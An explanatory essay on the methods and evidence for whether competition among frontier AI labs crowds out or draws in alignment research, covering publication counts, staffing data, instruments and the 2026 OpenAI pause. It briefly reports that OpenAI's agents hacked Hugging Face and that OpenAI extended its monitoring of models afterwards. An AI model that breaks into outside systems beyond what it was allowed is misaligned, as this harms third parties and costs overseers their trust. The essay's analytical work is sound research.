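The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the increase in competition, the companies' safety share would have changed by as many points as the universities' did. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts usually check whether the two groups moved together before competition increased. The result also depends on whether the shared change is assumed to be equal in points or in percentage terms. If hot weather cuts coffee sales by the same percentage everywhere, instead of by the same number of cups, then the first café lost about 27 cups because of the weather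 and only 3 because of the beans.

Investment is a problem for the comparison with universities, because Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI but not in Berkeley. If OpenAI would have received some of that money even without rivals, and the money changed its safety share, then the trends at companies and universities would not have been parallel in the absence of competition. The estimate would then attribute an effect of investment to competition. At best, the comparison with universities helps remove the effect of public attention. Comparing companies with one another might work better, but only if some faced much more competition than others while raising similar amounts of money.

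### Papers from five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected data that look well suited to the method. They found 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images, such as chatbots) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 1,178 of these papers as being about safety and reliability. This category is much wider than alignment research because it includes bias, privacy and policy.

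Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half a paper. By this count, safety research made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

That gap of four points is only one difference, and the formula needs two. Both percentages cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the companies' share rose or fell as competition increased. Imagine that 30% of the company papers came out before the increase and 70% after it, and that the universities' share never changed. Two very different histories would then produce the same totals:

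| | Companies before | Companies after | Universities throughout | Companies overall | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition crowds out safety research | 23% | 13% | 12% | 16% | −10 points |
| Competition draws in safety research | 9% | 19% | 12% | 16% | +10 points |

The company average also mostly reflects Google DeepMind, which wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers after the adjustment for authorship. OpenAI wrote 64 and Anthropic 62. Even if both had stopped doing safety research, the average would have moved by only a few points.

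A few missing papers matter when labs publish so little. OpenAlex, the research database that supplied most of the data, contains nothing from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from Meta's. They also report that the main InstructGPT paper, one of the best-known alignment papers from any company, seems to be missing.

The yearly counts cover all generative AI research, not safety specifically. Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, but also at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted about a third more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so it would be surprising if several leading universities had actually cut back on language model research that year. Incomplete records may explain part of the fall at all of these institutions. Without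 the universities for comparison, someone looking at Google DeepMind would probably have attributed its whole decline to secrecy.

### What three labs put on their websites

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, compared the labs with one another. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (since 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (since 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (since 2023). He used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the post or paper was to be about safety, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time. The share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

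This is weak evidence of crowding out at Anthropic and drawing in at OpenAI. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year. If three of a year's six posts concern safety, and the six are a random sample of the lab's work, the 95% range for the true share is about 12% to 88%. Fitting a curve across years reduces this uncertainty, but Finke's 90% ranges for the three labs still overlap or nearly do.

The decline at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that Finke had not searched the separate website of the company's alignment researchers, and listed 15 examples of what he had missed. Finke replied that he would have to make a second version. In a hypothetical year with 30 posts on Anthropic's main site, 12 of them about safety, adding 15 safety posts from the other site would raise the safety share from 40% to 60%.

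Another reader thought that public data could not answer the question at all. Labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so most of the work that belongs in the denominator of the safety share is missing. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research on other sciences, which makes its safety share look low next to OpenAI's. Finke had expected the labs to publish at least their successful results, perhaps six months late. He also suggested that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as ever, while the people who build its products have become more vocal.

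Even with perfect classification, his data couldn't support a test of parallel trends. Google DeepMind's index starts after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic's posts begin less than two years before it, and OpenAI published only a handful of posts in a typical year.

### Staff and job advertisements

Counting safety staff avoids the problem of unpublished work, but the labs don't release the numbers. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson from March 2026, gives outside estimates. The London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to provide more accurate ones.

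Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while McAleese's 2025 dataset has 40. Politis' *Κολοσσός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προσλαμβάνει 32 ειδικούς*, a Cypriot newspaper's summary of reporting by Axios, says that Anthropic claims to employ hundreds of people solely on safety. An analyst who used McAleese's figure for 2025 and Glass.ai's for 2026 would conclude that Anthropic's safety staff had tripled in a year. Different definitions probably explain most of that gap. McAleese aimed to count full-time technical staff, while Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for a reward.

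More safety staff also don't necessarily mean more alignment research. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for experts in dangerous fields who can test its models and strengthen its defences before release. Politis reports 32 of these roles, in subjects such as explosives, nuclear weapons and financial fraud. Filling all of them would increase Glass.ai's count by 27% without adding anyone who works on making models do what people intend.

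Job advertisements allow a before-and-after comparison, but of sales hiring rather than safety work. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Subtracting OpenAI's 10-point increase from Anthropic's 14-point increase gives an estimated effect of competition of +4 points if Anthropic was the company more exposed to it, but the estimate becomes −4 if OpenAI was. The method can't determine which company was more exposed, and both had strong rivals throughout.

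The choice of unit can also greatly change the result. In their figures, technical roles that help customers adopt AI rose from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's. Both shares rose by 6 points, so the difference-in-differences is zero. But Anthropic's share multiplied by 2.2 and OpenAI's by about 1.5, so Anthropic's growth factor was 42% larger. An analyst would therefore find no effect if they assumed that both shares would otherwise have risen by the same number of points, but a large effect if they assumed equal percentage growth.

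Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. These are shares, so the number of research openings may still have grown. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or to none. They don't report safety roles separately, but Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of both companies' advertisements, and someone could count the alignment roles in it. That would produce a better series than any of the headcounts, though for only two companies.

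Counts of safety jobs have given mixed results. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists jobs that it thinks could help reduce the largest risks. In 2025, its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI than a year earlier and more at Google DeepMind. Yet Finke found a rising safety share in OpenAI's publications. Both could be true if OpenAI had already hired the people who wrote them. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter that used an AI system to sort job advertisements, found the most safety openings at Anthropic, but its safety category includes ordinary security engineers. It also put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above Denain and Hutcheson's figures, so the two counts would probably disagree about alignment jobs too.

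### Universities are not unexposed

The formula assumes that competition between labs doesn't affect universities, but university researchers study the models that the labs race to release. If competition raised the safety share by 5 points at both companies and universities, the formula would estimate an effect of zero. Statisticians call an effect on the comparison group a spillover. Here the spillover may be larger than the effect on the companies, since most of the additional safety papers at the main conferences apparently came from outside the labs.

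Universities also lose people to the labs. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, lists three economists and two philosophers who had recently left academic jobs for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor of economics, philosophy or political science in the United States. He thinks access to the models may tempt people even more than the money does. None of the five was hired as an alignment engineer, but the pay and the access presumably attract computer scientists too.

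A researcher's move from a university to an AI company can badly distort the estimate. If a professor who writes four safety papers a year joins a company and keeps publishing at the same rate, the companies gain four papers a year and the universities lose four. The difference-in-differences estimate is then +8, although the total hasn't changed. If the company doesn't let her publish, the companies gain nothing and the universities still lose four, so the estimate is +4 although four fewer papers are published.

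Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few joint papers between universities and companies. They also mention that experts constantly move back and forth between the two, though they did not study these moves. Because of this movement, the small number of joint papers does not show that universities are a clean comparison group.

The same double counting can occur between companies. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which Jan Leike helped lead. According to Mint, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year and Leike left. He now leads alignment at Anthropic. A comparison of the two labs counts his move twice, as a loss for OpenAI and a gain for Anthropic, even if he does as much alignment research as before.

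### Companies with different missions

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so its staff and research topics were unusual from the start. The formula subtracts any constant difference of this kind, but the estimate will be biased if different missions lead to different trends.

Growth alone could do this. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates by the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Since 2022, the number of these staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. Over three years, these rates would multiply the number of staff by 16 at Anthropic, almost 8 at OpenAI and 2 at Google DeepMind.

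Suppose a young lab grows from 40 researchers and engineers, half of them working on safety, to 640. It needs many of the new staff to run its data centres and build its products, so only a quarter of the 640 work on safety. A company that started with a large share of its staff on safety could follow this path even without rivals. If the comparison treats that company as the one exposed to competition, the analyst will mistake the effect of its growth for competition crowding out safety research.

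Researchers also choose their employers. Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. In Zeki's data, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If the researchers who care most about alignment tend to choose Anthropic, its safety output will rise relative to its rivals' even if competition creates no additional alignment research.

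These choices are partly a result of competition, but an analyst can't learn the total amount of alignment research from how the labs divide the researchers among themselves.

### Five companies and ten pairs

With so few companies, even a large difference could be due to chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the supposed cause had no effect. A simple way to calculate it is to relabel the companies in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

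In a hypothetical example, two of the five companies are more exposed to competition. Their safety shares rise by 8 and 6 points, while those of the other three change by +1, 0 and −2. The exposed pair gains 7 points on average and the others lose a third of a point, a gap of about 7.3 points. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, and no other pair produces a gap as large. The p-value is therefore 1/10, or 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

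The p-value would still be 0.1 if the exposed pair had gained 80 and 60 points, because ten groupings allow nothing smaller. Having 9,439 papers doesn't lower this minimum, because a change in a company's publication rules affects all its papers at once, so they are not thousands of independent tests of how companies respond to rivals. With two exposed companies, the analyst would need at least seven companies in total to get a p-value below 0.05, since seven companies give 21 pairs and a smallest p-value of 0.048.

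An analyst who chooses the exposed pair after seeing the results can always get a p-value of 0.1, since one of the ten pairs must have the largest gap. But the pair is hard to choose in advance. Google DeepMind might be less exposed than Anthropic because Google has other sources of income, or more exposed because chatbots threaten those sources.

Adding the six universities would allow a p-value as small as about 0.002, since there are 462 ways to choose five institutions from eleven. But relabelling the institutions makes sense only if they were otherwise interchangeable, and MIT would never have been in OpenAI's position. A tiny p-value would show that companies and universities had changed differently, but investment could still be the cause.

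### Competition changes what companies publish

Competition can also change what labs publish without changing their research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead. Nolan adds that the new rules included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. The rules particularly affected work that could reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products.

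Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company acknowledged a change of policy, and dates the change to 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies in general as keeping research private that they might once have shared.

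The effect on safety research can go either way. A study of how to trick Gemini, Google's chatbot, into giving dangerous advice is safety research, but it also exposes a weakness in a product. Finke says safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind find it harder to get permission to publish, though this is second-hand. On the other hand, a lab has less reason to hide a method for making models honest than one for making them more capable.

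The bias depends on which kind of research a company hides more:

published safety papers / other published papers = (safety studies / other studies) × (fraction of safety studies published / fraction of other studies published)

Safety can make up a much larger share of a lab's publications than of its actual research. For example, a hypothetical lab at first publishes 80% of both its safety research and its other research. After rivals appear, it does more of both but publishes only half of its safety studies and a tenth of the rest.

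| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety studies | 100 | 130 |
| Other studies | 400 | 600 |
| Safety share of all research | 20% | 18% |
| Published safety papers | 80 | 65 |
| Other published papers | 320 | 60 |
| Safety share of published papers | 20% | 52% |

The lab's safety research grew by 30%, but an outsider would see the number of safety papers fall by 19% and the safety share more than double. Both changes are in the wrong direction. Comparing the lab with a university wouldn't help, because a university has no commercial reason to hide its results.

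Selective publication could easily explain the gap between 16% and 12% in the data from Strauss and colleagues. With their counts in the formula, the gap disappears if companies are about 1.44 times as likely to publish a safety study as any other study, while universities are equally likely to publish either. This would be true if, for example, companies published 72% of their safety studies and 50% of the rest. If labs withhold most of their work on capabilities, safety could be a smaller share of research at companies than at universities.

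An embargo can also cause a temporary drop in the number of papers a lab publishes. If a lab starts holding back 40 papers a year for six months each, about 20 of them will be missing from the first year's total. The total returns to 40 from the second year on, because papers delayed from the previous year make up for those delayed until the next. An analyst who compared only the year before the embargo with its first year would wrongly conclude that competition had halved this part of the lab's output.

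The comparison with universities is more useful as evidence about publishing itself. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for particular risks. They found 24 company papers and 28 university papers on errors such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, spam and phishing, they found only 8 company papers and 53 university papers. As a share of all their papers, companies published twice as many on errors as universities did, and about a third as many on misinformation. The keyword searches are crude and the counts are small, but the contrast is too large to come from a few misclassified papers.

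Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, whereas misinformation often harms someone other than the customer. The pattern therefore fits the idea that companies publish work that improves their products, but a monopolist with customers might show the same pattern. The companies' output has accelerated most in alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation for this focus, which is that many people at the labs worry about future catastrophes and consider the model itself the main source of danger. Those people might well have chosen the same subjects at a lab without rivals.

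## Looking for an event that changed competition alone

Labs with different rivals also differ in money, staff and mission, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of competition. An outside event sometimes can, if it changes competition and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the café owner wants to know whether the café across the street makes her train her staff more. Comparing busy streets with quiet ones won't tell her, because cafés on busy streets have both more rivals and more money for training. But if a burst pipe closes the other café for a month and she cuts training from 10 hours a week to 7, competition probably accounted for those 3 hours.

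Economists call something like the burst pipe an instrument, meaning an outside influence that changes competition and can affect the outcome only through competition. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Relevance:** it changes competition noticeably. A leak that closes the other café for one afternoon would tell the owner nothing.
- **Exclusion:** it affects the outcome by no other route. If the flood also closes the street, she loses customers and may cut training for that reason.

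Data can show whether an event changed competition, but the claim that it affected alignment research only through competition depends mostly on argument, because nobody can observe what the event would have done if competition had stayed the same.

An analyst with a good instrument can estimate the total effect by division:

effect of competition = change in alignment research due to the event / change in competition due to the event

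A small violation of exclusion distorts the estimate most when the event hardly changes competition. In the earlier invented example, each point of competition added 0.3 points of alignment work in total. Suppose an event raises competition by 10 points and adds 1 point of alignment work by another route. Alignment work rises by 4 points, so the estimate is 0.4, fairly close to the true value. If the event raises competition by only 1 point and still adds 1 point by the other route, alignment work rises by 1.3 points and the estimate is 1.3, more than four times the true value.

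An event violates the exclusion restriction if it brings in money directly, but not if a lab raises money because a rival has appeared, since that money is part of competition's total effect.

### Reforms and patents in Britain

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied how competition affects invention. They matched American patent records to the accounts of 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured invention as the average number of patents per firm in each industry and year, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital, because firms with strong rivals can't charge much more than their costs.

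A simple comparison of competition and invention could mislead, because invention also affects competition. A firm with a valuable patent may get ahead of its rivals and earn a higher margin, which would make competition look worse for invention than it is.

Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that came from governments. Britain privatised industries such as steel and telecoms, and its competition authority forced changes on others, including brewing in 1986 and razor blades in 1990. The European single market removed trade barriers from 1988, which most affected industries that had been well protected. Because the reforms reached different industries at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences reasoning. The reforms had political or legal motives, which had little obvious connection to how inventive an industry was.

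They predicted each industry's competition from the reforms and from other variables, such as imports in the same industries in the United States and France. Any variation in competition they couldn't predict might have resulted from the industry's own inventions, so they controlled for it when they estimated competition's effect on patents.

Patents rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Without the instruments, the study's coefficients put the peak at a profit margin of about 5%. An industry with a 10% margin would have about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin about 31% fewer. With the instruments, the peak moves only to about 6%.

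The reforms may have affected research in ways other than through competition. A privatised company gets new owners, who might change its research budget whatever its rivals do, and the single market gave exporters more customers as well as more competitors. But these objections apply to different reforms, so a problem with one wouldn't necessarily affect the others.

The upside-down U has since influenced research on competition policy and international trade, as Griffith and Van Reenen describe in a review. If alignment research responded to competition in the same way, even a perfect instrument would measure the effect only near one level of competition. An estimate for 2019, when there were few frontier labs, might have the opposite sign from one for today.

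### Races to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied whether scientists do less careful work when another team might publish first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of three-dimensional protein structures. Every structure in it has standard quality scores, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve. Their main sample had 20,434 structures, each the first one solved for its protein.

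For each structure, they used facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how often other scientists would cite it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Promising structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, compared with a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much structures typically differ from the average.)

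Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they lose less when another team solves a structure first. If promising proteins are harder, the genomics groups should struggle with them too.

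The genomics groups' promising structures were also lower in quality than their unpromising ones, but the gap was about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for everyone else. The difference of about 0.4 is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. It assumes that any extra difficulty of promising structures lowers quality equally in both groups. They consider the estimate conservative because the genomics groups may care a little about races.

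The instrument for competition was whether a protein came from humans. Human proteins attract more teams because of their possible medical uses, and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to involve a race. The results imply that this extra competition lowered the quality of the work on them by about 0.23 standard deviations. Dividing 0.23 by 0.033 gives a drop of about 7 standard deviations for going from no chance of a race to a certain one, but that change in competition is far bigger than any in the data.

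The division also magnifies mistakes. If human proteins were 0.05 standard deviations worse for a reason unrelated to competition, the estimate would be wrong by 1.5. Hill and Stein checked whether human proteins were more complex and found them, if anything, slightly simpler. Medical interest may bring in money as well as rivals, the same problem that AI investment causes. However, extra money seems more likely to raise quality than to lower it.

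Finally, they surveyed 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. They told some, chosen at random, that a rival team was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told not to, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they planned to make. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses from several sciences, found effects in the same direction in nearly every field.

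This evidence shows that researchers can sometimes separate competition from other causes. But it concerns how carefully scientists work, so it is not evidence that competition reduces the amount of alignment research.

### What the frontier labs lack

| | British industries | Protein structures | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 354 combinations of industry and year | 20,434 structures | 5 developers |
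| Outcome | Patents weighted by citations | Standard quality scores | Papers, posts or staff, with no common definition |
| Source of variation | Reforms at different times in different industries | Differences in scientific and medical interest | Events that reach most labs at once |

Aghion and colleagues used reforms targeted at nine British industries between 1981 and 1990, as well as the single market. If Britain had privatised only steel, they couldn't have distinguished the effect of competition from anything else that happened to the steel industry in 1987. A few events in the AI industry may have changed competition alone, but each has to be judged mostly on its own.

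### Google's merger, DeepSeek and chip controls

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered competition. The merger left one fewer research group, but both groups already belonged to the same parent company. Google said the merger would speed up its progress in AI, which would put more pressure on OpenAI.

The 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind wasn't an outside influence on competition, because Google carried it out while trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The two groups pooled their computing power, which could have changed their alignment research even if competition had stayed the same. Google DeepMind adopted stricter publishing rules around that time, so a count of its papers could misrepresent how much research it did. OpenAI also received large investments that year, and xAI entered the market.

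DeepSeek's R1 is a better candidate. The Chinese company released this model, which worked through problems step by step, in January 2025. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, apparently at a much lower cost. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its stock-market value in a day. Investors had clearly not expected R1, and American labs now had a serious competitor that gave its model away, so the release was probably relevant.

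But R1 fails on exclusion because it could have affected alignment research through routes other than competition. Anyone could download the model and read its reasoning in full, whereas OpenAI hid most of o1's. This let a doctoral student study whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it does, even if no American lab felt threatened. R1 also changed investors' expectations about how much computing power AI needs, so it could have affected investment directly.

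Funding was also growing at the time. The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Over 2025, corporate AI investment and Coefficient Giving's safety commitments both more than doubled. ICLR 2026 would have been the first main conference to include six-month projects inspired by R1. Safety's share of papers did rise that year, but it would probably have risen without R1.

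Export controls at least come from a government, as the British reforms did. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the rules several times since. For Chinese companies, the controls fail on exclusion almost by definition, because AI investment includes computing power. A Chinese lab with fewer chips can run fewer alignment experiments even if its rivals haven't changed.

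For American labs, the controls look more promising, since they could weaken Chinese rivals without taking chips away from American companies. But their relevance is limited, because OpenAI's main rivals in 2022 were other American labs. Even now, the controls don't seem to have removed the fear of China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one, yet Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the US can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

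The first controls also came less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so in a before-and-after comparison, some of ChatGPT's effects would look like effects of the controls. Later changes to the rules avoid this overlap, but companies often knew about them in advance and could buy chips early.

### The pauses and departures of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. If the most prominent lab slows down, its competitors should feel less pressure, so we might be able to see how alignment research changes when competition weakens.

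This event clearly fails on exclusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Both would have led OpenAI to do more safety work whether or not it paused.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended its monitoring of models, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had strengthened its alignment requirements since the hack.

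The instrumental-variables formula can give the wrong sign in such a case. Suppose the hack adds 8 points of alignment work and the pause lowers competition by 2 points. If each point of competition adds 0.3 points of alignment work, the pause removes 0.6 points, and alignment work rises by 7.4. Dividing 7.4 by −2 gives −3.7, so an analyst would conclude that competition greatly reduces alignment research, although in this example competition increases it.

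The safety share would be misleading too. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its newly secured computer systems, while many other projects stayed paused. If a lab normally runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and a pause stops 60 of the other 90, safety's share rises from 10% to 25% without any extra safety research.

Even the fall in competition is doubtful. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up. Two weeks is also much shorter than a typical research project.

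Staff changes are no easier to use. In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research departments and its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reorganisations like these can change the number of people with "safety" in their job titles even if everyone keeps doing the same work.

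In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, while they say the company punished them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. If their account is right, the dismissals were partly a response to safety work, so they weren't an outside influence on it.

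Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic has a similar problem. He left in protest at the race, and KJZZ reports that the hack contributed to his decision, so competition was one cause of his departure. An instrument has to change competition without being caused by it.

### When several flawed events would help

An optimist could still hope to learn something by combining the events, despite these faults. If several imperfect comparisons give similar results, they could all be wrong only if their errors were in the same direction.

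Hill and Stein studied competition in two ways, each with a different weakness. Their comparison with the genomics groups could mislead if promising proteins were harder for one group than for the other. Their survey avoids that problem because they assigned the imaginary rivals at random, but scientists may not do what they say they would. The two results agree, which is informative because there is no obvious reason for both weaknesses to produce the same false result.

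The value of agreement depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that four events each have a 70% chance of indicating the correct sign of competition's effect, and that positive and negative effects seemed equally likely beforehand. If the errors are independent and all four events indicate a positive effect, the probability that it really is positive is

0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) ≈ 97%

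If one bias determines all four results, they are right or wrong together, so three of the four events add nothing and the probability stays at 70%. Even a 50% chance of such a bias lowers the probability from 97% to about 75%.

The AI events very probably share a bias, because investment and attention were growing during nearly all of them. There would have been more alignment research after the merger and after R1 regardless of how competition changed. An analyst who assumed that both events increased competition would find a positive effect twice and might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

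Events that reduce competition would help more than further events that increase it. In this example, competition again adds 0.3 points of alignment work per point, and other causes add 5 points after each event:

| Event | Change in competition | Due to competition | Due to other causes | Observed change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival appears | +10 | +3 | +5 | +8 | +0.8 |
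| A rival leaves | −10 | −3 | +5 | +2 | −0.2 |

Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the correct +0.3, because the growth from other causes biases them in opposite directions. If both had been positive, growth from other causes alone couldn't have explained that.

Averaging the estimates works only if other causes add about the same amount each time, which would not be true of the 2026 pauses. If a safety incident caused the rival's departure and raised the contribution of other causes from 5 points to 12, the second estimate would be −0.9 and the average about −0.05. Gaining and losing a rival would also need to have equal and opposite effects, and the British patent results give some reason to doubt that they do.

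The event closest to changing competition alone would be the closure of a frontier lab because of fraud elsewhere in its parent company, much as FTX's bankruptcy closed the Future Fund. Investors would still want to put money into AI, and no model would have misbehaved. But the lab's alignment researchers would soon take jobs with its rivals, so an analyst would still have to separate the effect of losing a competitor from the effect of its staff joining other labs.

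## What can be said without a clean comparison

No frontier lab has closed because of fraud elsewhere in its parent company, so any answer now has to rely on weaker evidence. Company documents sometimes show that rivals influenced a decision. Counting the papers with lab authors gives an upper limit on how many the labs can have added themselves. If the causes multiplied one another's effects, the credit can be divided between them arithmetically, but there is more than one way to do it.

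### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. It gave the danger of such systems as its reason and named no rival. The announcement also urged machine-learning researchers to switch to alignment and apply for jobs, so competition for staff may have played some part, but nothing in the text proves it.

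OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although the team had never come close to using 20%. In May 2024 Jan Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

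This looks like crowding out, and competition may well have contributed. But Kahn's sources also blamed office politics. Sutskever had voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. That left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments about chips, though one source said the shortage had begun earlier. A monopolist with as many customers as ChatGPT would also have been short of chips. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders put other uses of chips ahead of this team, but not that they did so because of a rival.

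Even the size of the broken promise is unclear, because according to one source OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the company had secured 100,000 chips (an invented figure), the promise could have meant 20,000 chips in each of the four years, or 20,000 in total. That total could have been split into 5,000 a year, or into 1,000 a year at first with most of the 20,000 in the fourth year. The team could therefore have been owed anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000 chips in its first year. The promise also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. By the end of 2025, 20,000 chips would have been about 1% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates the company was using.

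### Anthropic's rule about rivals

Anthropic has come closer to stating a counterfactual. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made any delay depend on its competitors:

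| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon match its highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All those with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

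If a careless rival is close behind, this list doesn't require Anthropic to delay at all. Whether Anthropic holds back a model could therefore depend on who else is about to build one, even if the model's dangers are the same. But a rival with a better safeguard gives Anthropic a reason to do more, so under this list competition can either reduce safety work or increase it.

The list concerns delays and safeguards, which can't be converted into an amount of alignment research. Anthropic might use a six-month delay to move 50 people to alignment, or it might keep the same alignment team and spend the time protecting its models from theft.

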